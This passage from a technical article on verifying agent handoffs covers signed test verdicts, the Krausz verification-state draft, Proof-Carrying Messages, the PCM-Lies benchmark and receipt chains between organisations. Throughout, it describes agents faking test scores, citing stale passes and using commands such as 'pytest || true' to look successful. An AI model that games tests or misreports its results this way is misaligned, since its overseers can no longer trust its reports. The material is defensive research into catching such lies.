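Birkholz and colleagues also describe a combination in which the receiver requests a result and returns it to the Attester for use elsewhere. B could similarly request the library's first verdict and pass it on to C, which would itself check the signature and the library's digest. One test run would then serve both agents, and A could never suppress the result.

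Reusing a result saves work, but the verdict may be stale. Birkholz and colleagues note that the underlying state can change immediately after the Verifier produces a result, so a receiver can only limit how old a result may be. A recent signature may also cover older measurements. In a VSA, `timeVerified records` when the issuer checked the artefact against the policy, but the tests may have run days earlier. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values still hold when it signs them.

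### The Krausz draft: signed verdicts on factual claims

Agents also hand over claims about the world, and a simple pass or fail suits these less well. For example, a procurement agent may rely on the claim that a supplier holds a certain licence when one source confirms the licence and another has no record of it. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that indicates whether an agent should act on such a claim or halt. It is an individual Internet-Draft, draft-krausz-verification-state-03, without IETF endorsement. It appeared in October 2026 and expires in April 2027.

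The issuer puts each claim it checks into one of four states. If the claim is that all 50 billing tests pass, the states could arise as follows:

| State | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| `verified` | The evidence supports the claim | The test log shows 50 passes |
| `contradicted` | The evidence conflicts with the claim | The log shows 31 passes |
| `indeterminate` | A check ran but did not settle the matter | Two runs disagree for no known reason |
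| `not_evaluated` | No check took place | The test service crashed before the first test |

An `indeterminate` result needs a reason code, which is `divergence` if the evidence conflicts, as with the two runs, or `absence` if the check produced no signal, as with an empty log. The code `instrument_failure` can accompany any state and means the issuer's own tools failed.

Krausz gives an example of why this last distinction matters. One party queried a server at a high rate and received 3,008 "too many requests" responses in nineteen days. Another queried the same address once a day and received none. The first party had caused the refusals itself, so reporting them as a server fault would have been wrong. Likewise, in a handoff, B should not treat a crash at the test service as evidence against A's library.

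#### From state to decision

A receipt contains the state, a confidence value between 0 and 1, and the outcome of adversarial probing, in which the issuer tests whether its finding withstands hostile input. A published mapping document turns these inputs into a recommendation and then into `act` or `halt`. The result is `act` if the state is `verified`, the confidence is at or above the threshold, and the probing outcome is `resilient`; otherwise it is `halt`. If the issuer skipped the probing, the agent must halt even if the issuer is almost certain of the claim. The agent must also halt if the receipt is missing, malformed or expired.

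B can check the issuer's decision itself. After verifying the signature, B fetches the mapping document and compares its digest with the one in the receipt. B then applies the document's rules to the signed inputs and checks that the resulting recommendation and decision match those in the receipt.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a bug makes the issuer's software sign `act` on a receipt with confidence 0.62. The signature is valid, so a receiver that checks only the signature will act, but one that recomputes the decision will get `halt` and reject the receipt. The issuer also cannot secretly lower the threshold for a favoured customer, because the threshold is in the mapping document and changing that document changes its digest. When the rules change, the issuer publishes a new document, and receivers can still check older receipts against the old one.

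This recomputation does not test the issuer's inputs, so an issuer that inflates the confidence from 0.62 to 0.91 still produces a consistent receipt. Krausz requires issuers to publish the dataset and method they used to calibrate their confidence values, and advises receivers to test a sample of receipts periodically. An honest issuer can also be wrong. One working implementation scored 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a dataset for checking real-world claims against evidence from the web.

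The draft also handles tool failures incompletely. It tells issuers to halt on `instrument_failure`, but the current mapping document predates reason codes and doesn't account for them. If an issuer wrongly signed `act` on a `verified` receipt marked with a tool failure, the recomputation could confirm that decision. Krausz acknowledges that a new mapping document has to fix this. Until then, B's checker should test the reason code itself.

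#### Pinned evidence

A web address in a receipt is weak evidence because the page can change or disappear. Krausz therefore lets issuers pin each source by recording a digest of the exact bytes they received. The receipt also combines the digests of all pinned sources into a single value, a Merkle root, which B can recompute to check that the list is consistent. If B later obtains the same bytes, it can confirm they are the ones the issuer judged and reassess the claim.

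Pinning does not show that the issuer listed every source it found or chose its sources fairly. Only the issuer vouches for the retrieval time, and the digest cannot show whether the page has changed since then. An issuer must pin every source whose content it received, but a reader cannot tell from the receipt whether the issuer falsely reported receiving no content from a source.

B can also act without seeing any of the evidence. The evidence list is optional, and if it is missing, or B does not hold the pinned content, the evidence check returns `unknown`, which does not cause a halt. For high-stakes actions, B's operator may want to require B to obtain the content first.

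The receipt identifies the claim by its text or by a digest of that text, so in the billing example the claim has to include the library's own digest.

Testing of the format is still early. An outside developer wrote a checker for the evidence rules and reported that its results matched 40 of 44 test cases. Krausz attributes the four mismatches to errors in the test cases, but nobody has reported running the checker on a corrected set.

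### A signed verdict or a second evaluation

B could ignore all these formats and run the 50 tests itself. It would no longer depend on the test service's honesty or the security of the service's key. It would still depend on the tests, because a library that detects the test inputs would also pass all 50 when B runs them.

#### Cost

Running 50 ordinary software tests is usually cheap, so if B has the suite, it may have little reason not to run them itself. Costs rise when the artefact is itself an agent and the verdict is a benchmark score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports running agents on several benchmarks at an average cost per evaluation of $13 to over $450. The researchers skipped one model on the most expensive benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several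 hundred dollars for frontier models. If five receivers each repeated a $450 evaluation, they would spend $2,250 on a result they could have got from one signed verdict. Oracle lists the reuse of expensive results as one of the two main purposes of Macaron's summaries.

#### Hidden tests

If every receiver needs a copy of the tests, A will probably see them eventually and can write code that does nothing but pass them. A test service can keep the suite secret and publish only its digest. Birkholz and colleagues recommend similar care with a Verifier's policies and reference values, since an attacker who knows them learns what the Verifier checks.

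Secrecy also has a drawback for B, whose operator can no longer read the tests and notice that none of them issues a refund. The operator may need an independent auditor to read them. The verdicts can also reveal what the tests examine if A may submit the library as often as it likes, because A can change one function at a time and compare the results. This is easier if the verdicts list failed tests by name. The service can reduce the leak by limiting submissions and reporting only pass or fail, but B then receives less detail too.

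#### Confidentiality

Sometimes B is not allowed to see the evidence. SLSA mentions suppliers whose names a company must keep secret for legal reasons, and security fixes that nobody may reveal before their release date. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* describes a team that keeps the details of its build pipeline private but lets users confirm that verification took place. In the billing example, the tests might use real customer invoices. B could not repeat them without the invoices, but it can check a signature on the result. The test service does need the invoices, so A's company has to trust it with them.

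### Spot checks

B can keep most of the savings from signed verdicts by re-running the evaluation for a random sample of handoffs. Suppose B selects each handoff independently with a probability of 10%, and a second run always exposes a faked score. A single fake then escapes selection with a probability of 0.9, and 20 fakes all escape with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

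1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

With *n* fakes and a selection probability *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives these results:

| Number of faked handoffs | 5% re-run | 10% re-run | 25% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks are good at catching an agent or evaluator that repeatedly fakes scores, but they stop few individual fakes. With 20 fakes and a 10% sample, B re-runs two of them on average and accepts the other 18. A single fake on an important job has a 90% chance of getting through. B should therefore always re-run the evaluation before an action it cannot undo, such as a large payment, and spot-check only routine handoffs.

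The calculation assumes that rerunning the tests always exposes a fake. If a rerun exposes it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 20 fakes falls from 88% to 64%, the same as with a 5% sample. If A has found a way to make bad work pass the tests, repeating them exposes nothing, however large the sample. To catch this, B should use different tests for its spot checks or ask a person to inspect the work.

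The sender and the evaluator must also be unable to predict which handoffs B will select. Otherwise they could behave honestly on those and cheat on the rest, so B should draw the sample after it receives the verdict. If the tests are secret, B can send the library to a second evaluator that also has them. Asking the original service again would expose a verdict forged with a stolen key, but a dishonest service could repeat its false result.

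A mismatch may come from an unreliable test suite rather than fraud, so B should repeat the evaluation before accusing anyone. If the mismatch persists, B's operator should stop accepting that issuer's verdicts and re-check the earlier handoffs that relied on them. The re-check is possible only if B has kept the artefacts and their signed verdicts.

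## Proof-Carrying Messages: tying a claim to records the sender cannot write

A test service can judge the finished library, but somebody has to run it, and A or B has to ask it for a verdict. Agents also run tests all the time while they work, but these runs usually leave nothing that B could check. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), which Ghosh published in October 2026, turns such a run into evidence. A's tool calls pass through a service that A does not control, the service records what happened, and A attaches the relevant records to its message. B can then check the records instead of relying on A's account.

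The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program's supplier also supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the user runs a small checker on the proof. PCM's evidence is weaker than a mathematical proof because it consists of signed records, which are only as trustworthy as the party that signed them.

Ghosh assumes that A may be entirely hostile. An attacker in control of A can write any message, choose the names of its tool calls, edit any file that A can edit, and resend old messages. The attacker does not control the signing service, its keys or its log.

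### How a test run becomes evidence

Suppose A wants to show B that the billing tests pass. In PCM, A can use a `tests_passed` claim, which states that a named command, such as `pytest tests/billing`, succeeded. Pytest, a test runner for Python, reports failure if any test fails, so a run with 31 passes and 19 failures cannot support the claim. The claim contains no count, so A cannot use it to state "50 of 50", and B cannot apply a lower threshold.

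The evidence reaches B in five steps:

1. A asks to run the command. The request goes to the attesting signer, the service that holds the keys and keeps the log. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records its decision.
2. The executor, a separate program, runs the command and reports the outcome to the signer over its own authenticated channel. The signer records the result.
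3. A drafts a message to B, fetches both records from the signer and attaches them to the claim, each with a proof that the record is in the log.
4. The signer signs the whole message, including the records, and sets the time and the nonce itself. It signs only in the name of the agent that makes the request.
5. B's checker verifies everything with a pinned key, without contacting A, the signer or the executor.

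Because the arguments of tool calls can be confidential, the signer does not store the readable command in the log. It stores an HMAC of the tool's name and arguments, keyed with a fresh random value called a salt, and gives the salt only to A. A can safely reveal the salt, unlike NabaOS's secret key, because in PCM the log protects the records from forgery. To support the test claim, A sends B the salt and the command, and B recomputes the HMAC and compares it with the one in the record. A cannot find a different command that produces the same HMAC. The arguments of A's other calls stay hidden.

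### Results that A reports and results that the executor records

A can also run a tool itself. The signer then records whatever result A reports and marks the record T1. It marks a result T2 if an authenticated executor or gateway reported it. Only a T2 result can prove a test claim. A T1 record shows that A reported a pass at a certain time, which may help an investigator later, but it gives B no more reason to believe the test passed than A's own statement would.

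A must not be able to set this mark. The signer derives it from the identity of the program that made the report and writes it in a part of the record that A cannot write to. If A puts `"tier": "T2"` into its own report, the checker ignores that field. SLSA applies the same principle to provenance from build platforms.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment that shows why it matters who writes the log. Researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent's actions. The harness that ran the agent logged its own activity in a hash chain, where each entry contains the digest of the previous one. That log exposed none of the 28, while a log outside the harness exposed all of them. A hash chain can reveal later edits to an entry, but not that an entry was false or missing from the start.

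A could still attach another agent's genuine pass, so the checker requires every record to belong to A's own session, which PCM calls a run, and to the log whose key signed the message. It checks the log as well as the run name because run names are unique only within one log. If it checked only the name, an attacker could register a victim's run name with another signer that B trusts and present the victim's records as its own.

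### Finding one record in a large log

A log may contain millions of records, and B needs to know that one of them is there without downloading the rest. PCM borrows its solution from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates so that anyone can notice a wrongly issued one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the hash tree that these logs use. A tree for seven records looks like this:

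```
               root
             /      \
           k          l
         /   \      /   \
        g     h    i     j
       / \   / \  / \    |
      a   b c   d e  f   r6
      |   | |   | |  |
     r0  r1 r2 r3 r4 r5
```

The letters *a* to *f* are the digests of records r0 to r5, and *j* is the digest of r6. Each digest higher up covers the two below it, so *g* covers *a* and *b*, and the root covers all seven records. The signer signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of records and the root.

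Suppose r3 is the executor's record of the billing tests. A sends B the record, the checkpoint and an inclusion proof consisting of the three digests *c*, *g* and *l*. B computes the rest:

```
d    = H(0x00 || r3)
h    = H(0x01 || c || d)
k    = H(0x01 || g || h)
root = H(0x01 || k || l)
```

H is the hash function and `||` joins two values. If the result equals the signed root, r3 is in the log. If A has changed even one character of r3, then *d*, *h*, *k* and the root all change and the check fails. The prefixes `0x00` and `0x01` distinguish records from the digests above them, so that nobody can pass off one of those digests as a record. PCM uses the record's digest as r3 in the tree.

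Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof. For a log of a million records, the proof contains 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The same tree can be used to check that nobody has rewritten old records. When the log held only r0 to r3, its root was *k*. Someone who kept *k* needs only *l* to compute the root for seven records. If the signer had since changed r3, combining the old *k* with *l* would no longer give the new root. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof.

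A dishonest log operator could show B one version of the log and C another, and both versions would pass these checks. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. As an optional defence, PCM can use witnesses like those in Sello. Witnesses sign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint they have seen, and B can require a minimum number of their signatures.

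### From the result of a claim to a verdict on the message

For `tests_passed`, PCM's three possible results have these exact meanings:

- `proven`: the records verify, and a T2 record shows that exactly this command succeeded.
- `unproven`: the claim has no evidence, rests on A's own report, or involves a tool that PCM does not recognise as a command line.
- `failed`: the records do not verify, they contain no such call, the executor recorded a failure, or the command is not an acceptable test command.

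The checker then combines the results into a verdict on the whole message. It returns `reject` if any claim failed, or if the message has a bad signature, is a replay or does not fit the format of the request. It returns `accept-unproven` if nothing failed but a claim in the message, or one that the request requires, is unproven. Otherwise it returns `accept`. A message can also carry a grant of authority, which is a signed permission that begins with a named person's approval. Agents can narrow this permission when they delegate it, but they cannot widen it.

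For the billing library, A might send any of the following:

| Evidence behind A's claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Executor's record of a successful run | `proven` | `accept` |
| A's own report of a successful run | `unproven` | `accept-unproven` |
| None | `unproven` | `accept-unproven` |
| Executor's record of a run with 19 failures | `failed` | `reject` |
| Executor's record, with one digit altered | `failed` | `reject` |

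`accept-unproven` means that B may read the message but should not rely on the unproven claim. In strict mode, a message that lacks a proof required by the request gets `reject` instead. Ghosh suggests running the checker before the language model sees anything. The checker can drop rejected messages and label each remaining claim as proven or as asserted by the sender, so the model does not have to work out which statements to trust.

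An honest claim can fail. In PCM, for example, an agent can claim that it reached a certain web host. If the host answers "404 Not Found", the agent did reach it, but the executor records an error and the claim fails. Zhao sets a higher standard for rejecting claims in a similar scheme, where the verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor may call a claim contradicted only if the records establish a violation, and if the violation is that something is missing, the relevant log must be complete. PCM is harsher on the sender, since a claim gets `failed` if the records contain no matching call. Ghosh defends a similar rule for approvals, arguing that senders choose their evidence and can always include the right records.

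### What "proven" says about a test run

A proven `tests_passed` claim means the command ran through the executor and exited successfully. Much of PCM's rulebook deals with commands that exit successfully regardless of the test results.

An honest executor records a success for `pytest || true` even if the tests fail, because the shell then runs `true`, which always succeeds. PCM allows only a single plain command that begins with one of 42 listed phrases, such as `pytest`, `go test` or `npm test`. It refuses `./pytest`, which might be a script that A wrote, and options that print a help text or list the tests without running them. It also bans every character that a shell might treat specially. An earlier draft split the command line with a Python function that parsed some inputs differently from the shell. In `pytest -q tests/x.py#|| true`, the function treated everything after `#` as a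 comment, while the shell ran `true`.

Some permitted commands, such as `go test -run NONE`, still run no tests, and a configuration file in A's folder can have the same effect. This also happens without an attacker. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined outdated references in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project and found that, among other effects, agents ran a documented test command that executed no tests and appeared to succeed. Ghosh therefore requires B to check the command against those that B's operator accepts.

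Even a real test run is evidence only about the code it executed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) points out that starting a test runner does not show that the code in question ever ran. If A has written the library to pass the tests without working correctly, the executor will still record a success and PCM will mark the claim as proven.

### PCM-Lies: 712 false messages

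Ghosh tested the protocol on PCM-Lies, a benchmark of 926 messages. Of these, 712 are lies in 16 classes, including invented events, misreported outcomes, altered records, replays, widened permissions and look-alike web addresses. The other 214 are true and serve as controls, including some that lack evidence or use unusual spellings.

The messages come from real runs. The test suites included 12 that passed, 12 that failed, and five that passed and then failed after a change to the code. Other runs involved fetching web pages from a local server, writing files and requesting human approval. The benchmark's generator labelled each message according to what had happened, without using any checker's output.

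PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as `accept-unproven` and accepted 10, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). The 76 include 36 lies that rested on the agent's own report. The benchmark also contains 36 true claims with the same kind of support, and PCM marked all of them `accept-unproven` too. It cannot tell these true claims from the lies, but it does not count an agent's own word as proof.

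When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the checker returned `accept-unproven` for all of them, so it did not flag any honest agent as lying.

#### Comparison with other protocols

| Checks that the receiver performs | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| Signed web requests with a replay check (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
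| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Plain A2A accepts every lie because it does not check message content. Signing the requests catches 30 of the 50 replays but none of the false statements, since a sender can sign its own lies.

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) uses the methods closest to PCM's. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies a published policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. Registration shows that the issuer made the statement, but not that the statement is true.

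In Ghosh's model of SCITT, receipts caught 162 lies, all of which involved forged or mismatched evidence. They missed false claims that cited true records. For example, A could attach a valid receipt for a failed test run and write that the tests passed. SCITT has no rule about which record supports which claim, and it does not separate an agent's own reports from an executor's. Birkholz and colleagues leave such rules to the receiver, who may apply further policies after checking the receipt. The figure of 550 therefore describes SCITT without the application rules that a real deployment might add.

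AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, uses signed mandates that record who authorised a purchase and under what conditions. The model of AP2 rejected 208 lies, nearly all of them about approvals and permissions. It accepted 504, including all 450 lies about tests, web hosts and files, which mandates do not cover. That count favours AP2, since the model rejected 63 approval lies only because the dataset lacked certain values. If a real system accepted those as well, it would accept 567 lies in total.

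Combining the three protocols still leaves 365 lies (51.3%). More signatures do not help if none of them ties A's claim to an event record that someone other than A wrote.

#### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Ghosh set four targets for PCM before the first run, and it missed two. It was supposed to accept no lies but accepted 10. It was also supposed to prove at least 99% of the honest claims that had suitable evidence but proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. The two unproven claims were about fetches that ended in a 404 response. PCM met the other two targets. It left every self-reported claim unproven, and two separately written checkers agreed on every message.

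The final figures also come from a repaired version of the protocol. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those had nothing to do with stale evidence. Six of the 13, for example, cited a person's approval of a smaller refund or of a different call. Ghosh changed the protocol, added 47 messages to test the changes and ran the benchmark again. The final result, 10 of 712 lies accepted, therefore shows that the repairs work, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found yet.

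Ghosh designed both the protocol and the 16 classes of lies, so the benchmark may lack attacks that an outsider would try. Ghosh also built models of the rival protocols from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results, instead of running the protocols' own software. All runs used a single computer, with the signer and the executor in one process. The mix of lies does not reflect how often agents tell each kind, so 1.4% is not an estimate of the error rate in practice.

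PCM's strictness also leads it to reject some true messages. The controls included 35 true messages in unusual forms, such as an amount written as `12000.0` where the format requires a whole number, and the checker rejected 18 of them.

### Size and delay

A typical message with one test claim is 4.2 KB, about nine times the size of the same message without proof. Median size ranges from 1.9 KB for a message with only a grant to 11.7 KB for one with three claims. B's language model never has to read the evidence, so the extra size does not add to the cost of running the model.

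The median time to check a message was 0.8 milliseconds with one checker and 1.2 with the other. The sender waits longer, because a proof needs a checkpoint that covers the new records, and the signer writes checkpoints on request at most once per second. A delay of about a second hardly matters when A has spent ten minutes repairing a library. Set-up is probably the larger burden, since the company that runs A has to route A's tool calls through a signer and an executor.

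### Why the ten accepted lies were stale verdicts

In all ten lies that PCM accepted, the agent cited something that had happened. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version.

The same could happen with the billing library:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | All 50 tests pass |
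| 10:04 | A changes the library |
| 10:06 | The tests fail |
| 10:07 | A sends B the record from 10:00 |

The record is genuine, the inclusion proof is valid, and the claim that the command succeeded is literally true. The log also contains the failure from 10:06, but A chooses which records to attach and leaves that one out. An inclusion proof shows only that a record is in the log, not what came after it. Ghosh stated this limit in the specification before running the benchmark.

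### Remedies for stale verdicts

#### Age limits

B can refuse evidence that is too old. With a five-minute limit, it would reject the record from 10:00, which is seven minutes old when A sends it. Ghosh measures the age from the oldest attached record to the time of the message, and the signer sets both times. Measuring from the newest record would not work, because A could attach a fresh one alongside the old one.

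An age limit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If A makes the change and the tests fail within two minutes, the old pass is still inside the limit. A very short limit forces honest agents to repeat tests whose results still hold.

A better rule is to refuse any evidence older than the last change. In the example, B would reject a test run from before 10:04, however recent it was. B has to learn the time of the change from a source that A cannot edit, such as the server that received the new code.

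#### Digests

For a file, B can compute the digest of the bytes it holds and compare it with the digest in the claim. If B had the current file, this check would expose the five file lies, because the current file's digest would differ from the first version's. Ghosh calls this the only check in the current version of PCM that fully rules out a later change.

The current test claim has no such digest. It identifies the command but not the code that the command tested, so A could test a good copy of the library and hand over a bad one, without changing the library after the run. The test service's signed verdict does not have this gap because it contains the library's digest.

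#### Binding the result to a version of the code

Ghosh plans to close the gap in a later version with a test claim that also includes a Git tree identifier. Git tracks versions of code, and a tree identifier is a digest of a complete set of files. The executor would copy those files into a new folder that A cannot write to, run the tests there and record the identifier. B would then compare it with the identifier of the code it is about to use.

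The executor has to run the tests in a new folder because A's own folder may contain files that Git has been told to ignore. One of these could be `conftest.py`, a file from which pytest reads settings, and it could change the test result without changing the identifier.

Comparing whole trees is strict, because correcting a typing error in the manual also produces a new identifier and makes the old result unusable. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) proposes a finer rule for claims that a programmer has fixed a problem. The evidence lists the pieces of code that the check depended on, called its footprint *F*, with the text φ(*u*) of each piece *u*. At a later revision *r*, a settled claim remains valid if

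txt_*r*(*u*) = φ(*u*) for every *u* in *F*,

where txt_*r*(*u*) is the text of the piece in that revision. Otherwise the evidence is stale. A change to the manual would leave the billing result valid, while a change to a rounding function that the tests call would not, even if that function is in another file. The rule fails if the footprint is incomplete. The implementation guarantees a complete footprint only for deterministic code and certain kinds of dependency, so comparing whole trees is the safer choice when B is unsure.

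Neither method covers everything outside the code. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) notes that changes to a program's dependencies, compiler or runtime can also invalidate earlier evidence. If B runs the same library with a newer version of Python, the identifiers will still match, but the tests might fail.

#### Showing everything since the test

Ghosh's other proposal would stop A from leaving out the later failure. When signing a message, the signer would add the position and digest of the latest record in A's run. A would have to attach every record from the test through that latest one. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, so a gap would be visible. A would have to send the failure from 10:06 along with the pass from 10:00, so its claim would fail. Each additional record adds about 1 KB to the message.

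This covers only that one run, so it would not show a failure in another session or a change made by another program. Zhao proves more generally that if a violation could occur without changing the independent records, no sound rule can establish from those records that none occurred. For example, an agent's signed log might verify and list three emails while the mail gateway shows four. For the billing library, a complete list of A's calls combined with the tree identifier would be stronger than either alone, because the identifier exposes changes to the code no matter who made them.

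### If someone takes over the signer or its key

B's checker verifies that the signer signed a record but can't tell whether the record is right. Anyone who steals the signer's key can write messages in the name of any agent in the log, with any date, and can invent test results and human approvals. One stolen key is enough because the current version of PCM uses the same key to sign messages, grants and checkpoints. Birkholz and colleagues tell issuers and transparency services in SCITT to avoid using one key for several purposes. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and grants as work for the next draft.

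Witnesses reduce the damage. If B requires their signatures, a thief who invents a test record must also get witnesses to sign a checkpoint that contains it. They will refuse if the checkpoint conflicts with the history they have seen. If they do sign, the honest signer's next checkpoint will conflict with the forged one and expose it. Witnesses do not sign messages or grants, so they do not protect against forged ones.

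Once B's operator learns of a theft, it should remove the key from the list of pinned keys. Every message signed with that key then fails, including honest ones, and honest agents have to request new proofs under a new key. The operator also has to treat everything B accepted since the theft as unverified. It should go by when B received each message, because the thief can put any date on a forgery.

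On 2 May 2020 an attacker broke into the servers of a Certificate Transparency log run by the certificate company DigiCert, through a flaw in the software that managed them. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, announced the next day that the log's signing key was compromised and that any timestamps the log had issued since the previous evening were suspect. The attacker did not seem to have noticed the key, and DigiCert (2020) did not believe that anyone had misused it, but the log was still retired. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour by a log, and that its policy therefore already required several timestamps. A forged timestamp from this log would not have met that requirement on its own.

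B could apply the same idea to important handoffs by requiring test runs under two independent signers. Under PCM, this would take two messages, because the evidence in a message must come from the log whose key signed it.

The executor also needs protection. PCM uses a tool's name to determine whether a call was a shell command. If an operator gave the name `Bash` to a tool that only sends web requests, a successful request could count as proof that the tests passed. The specification forbids this, but B's checker cannot detect it from the records. Ghosh suggests a later version could let receivers specify which executors they trust for each kind of tool.

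In a handoff between companies, PCM has the same weakness as other records that A's side signs. If A's company operates both the signer and the executor, it can record a pass that never happened, and B's checker will mark the claim as proven. If B does not trust A's company, an independent party would have to operate the signer and the executor, or B would need a verdict from its own test service.

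## Longer chains: receipts and co-signed links between organisations

In the handoffs so far, B received work directly from A. B now builds its invoicing service on A's billing library and hands both to C, which prepares the release. C may belong to a third company and has had no contact with A or the test service, so it has to decide how far to trust the "50 of 50" that B passes on.

### Three policies for C

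The simplest policy is for C to believe B's text. If A invented the figure and B copied it, C releases a service whose billing library fails 19 tests.

Under a stricter policy, C accepts the score only with a signed statement from B that B checked it. C then needs only B's key, and B can vouch for a verdict that it is not allowed to forward. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a similar record, the receiver admission receipt, in which a receiver confirms that it admitted a particular message under a particular policy. In 700 trials with valid signatures but altered references or states, the checker rejected every case for the expected reason. It did accept 100 cases with missing receipts, all in a mode where receipts were optional, so C should require them.

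B's signature proves only that B made the statement. B may have checked the score against a threshold of 30 passes and accepted a library that fails 19 of 50 tests. B's checker may also be faulty, or B's operator may lie. A useful statement would therefore contain the library's digest, the digest of the verdict B checked, the result (31 out of 50), and B's threshold.

C can also check the evaluator's verdict directly. B forwards the verdict unchanged, together with the library, and C repeats B's six checks with its own pinned copy of the test service's key and its own threshold. C then sees the score of 31 out of 50 even if B reports a different one. B can withhold the verdict, but C should treat a missing verdict as a failing one. If B chose the nonce, only B can use it to tell that the verdict is fresh, so C has to rely on the dates.

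| What went wrong | C believes B's text | C accepts B's signed statement | C checks the original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A invented the score and B never checked it | Accepts | Rejects, because B signed nothing | Rejects |
| B signed without checking | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A relay changed the score between B and C | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A fooled the evaluator | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

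Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, give receivers a similar choice. In the systems they study, each agent does part of a task and picks the agent that continues it. Every message contains the digest of the previous one, and the whole series of signed messages travels with the work. A receiver can verify only the last sender's signature, which takes less computation, or every signature and link. If B alters A's earlier message, C detects the change only with the full check. The agents still sign their own statements, so even the full check would confirm only that A wrote "50 of 50".

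### When B changes the library

To check the original verdict, C needs the exact file that the test service examined. Suppose B corrects a comment in the library before passing it on. C computes the digest, finds that it differs from the one in the verdict, and rejects the verdict. C is right to do so, because the test service never saw the new version and C cannot tell from a digest whether B changed a comment or how the library rounds invoices.

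B can send the edited library to the test service for a new verdict. If the evaluation is too expensive to repeat, B can send C both versions. The old verdict still applies to the original, C can see what B changed, and only the changes remain unverified.

B can often avoid the problem by placing the library in the service's package as a separate, unchanged file, which C can take out and check. This does not work if B compresses the library, merges it with other code or converts it to another format, because the digest then changes even if the library behaves as before.

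### A signed record of each change

A signed record can link a converted file to its original. Guan (2026) designed such records in *AEX* for language models that companies offer over the internet. An answer may pass through gateways that remove sensitive passages or combine a stream of fragments into a single message before it reaches the user. An ordinary signature from the provider would fail after any such change, even if the user trusts the gateway.

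In AEX, the provider signs the digest *d*₀ of its complete answer together with a digest of the request. Each gateway that changes the answer signs a receipt with the digest before the change, the digest after it and the name of the rule it applied. For two changes, the receipts form this chain:

*d*₀ → *d*₁ → *d*₂

The last party signs the whole record and attaches it to the answer. The receiver computes the digest of the answer it holds and checks that it equals *d*₂. It also checks that the chain starts at the provider's *d*₀, that each receipt begins with the digest that ended the previous one, and that every signature comes from a party it trusts. The receiver does not need the earlier versions, which may contain the passages that a gateway removed.

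The receiver cannot see those versions, so it cannot judge the changes. Guan states that AEX does not prove that a change was correct, reasonable or minimal. A gateway could delete the list of 19 failed tests from a report and sign the change as "shortening", and the chain would still verify.

The same holds if B applies the idea to the billing library. The test service's verdict covers *d*₀, and a signed packaging step links *d*₀ to *d*₁, the file C holds. C learns that the packager claims to have made *d*₁ from the tested library, but nobody has tested *d*₁ itself. If B holds the packager's key, B can sign such a link for any file. C has a better reason to apply the old verdict to *d*₁ if the packager is independent of B, though a new test run would be better still.

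AEX also limits what a receiver may conclude from an unfinished answer. When a provider streams an answer unchanged, it can sign checkpoints along the way, and the receiver can rely on the part that a checkpoint covers. Once a gateway rewrites the stream, AEX allows no checkpoints, because they would cover the provider's text rather than the text the receiver sees. An agent that starts work on a rewritten answer before it is complete is therefore using unverified text.

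In Guan's prototype, verification took a median of 0.50 milliseconds for a simple answer and 0.71 milliseconds for one with a signed change. All 100 benchmark runs passed verification, but they used a simulated provider on one computer and included only cases that were meant to succeed.

### What a combined score must contain

Suppose B's service uses the billing library, a tax library that passed 40 of 40 tests, and B's own untested code. B wants to give C a single score. Pooling the tests gives 71 of 90, or 79%. Averaging the two libraries' pass rates gives 81%, and taking the lower rate gives 62%. None of these figures covers B's own code or shows whether the parts work together.

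C can interpret the score only if B's record identifies the inputs and the rule for combining them. With shortened values, such a record could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "combined-score",
  "issuer": "agent-b.example.com",
  "artefact": "sha256:d20e...7a",
  "rule": "lowest-pass-rate@sha256:8c41...f2",
  "inputs": [
    {
      "artefact": "sha256:9f3c...e1",
      "verdict": "sha256:77ab...03",
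      "status": "verified",
      "passed": 31,
      "total": 50
    },
    {
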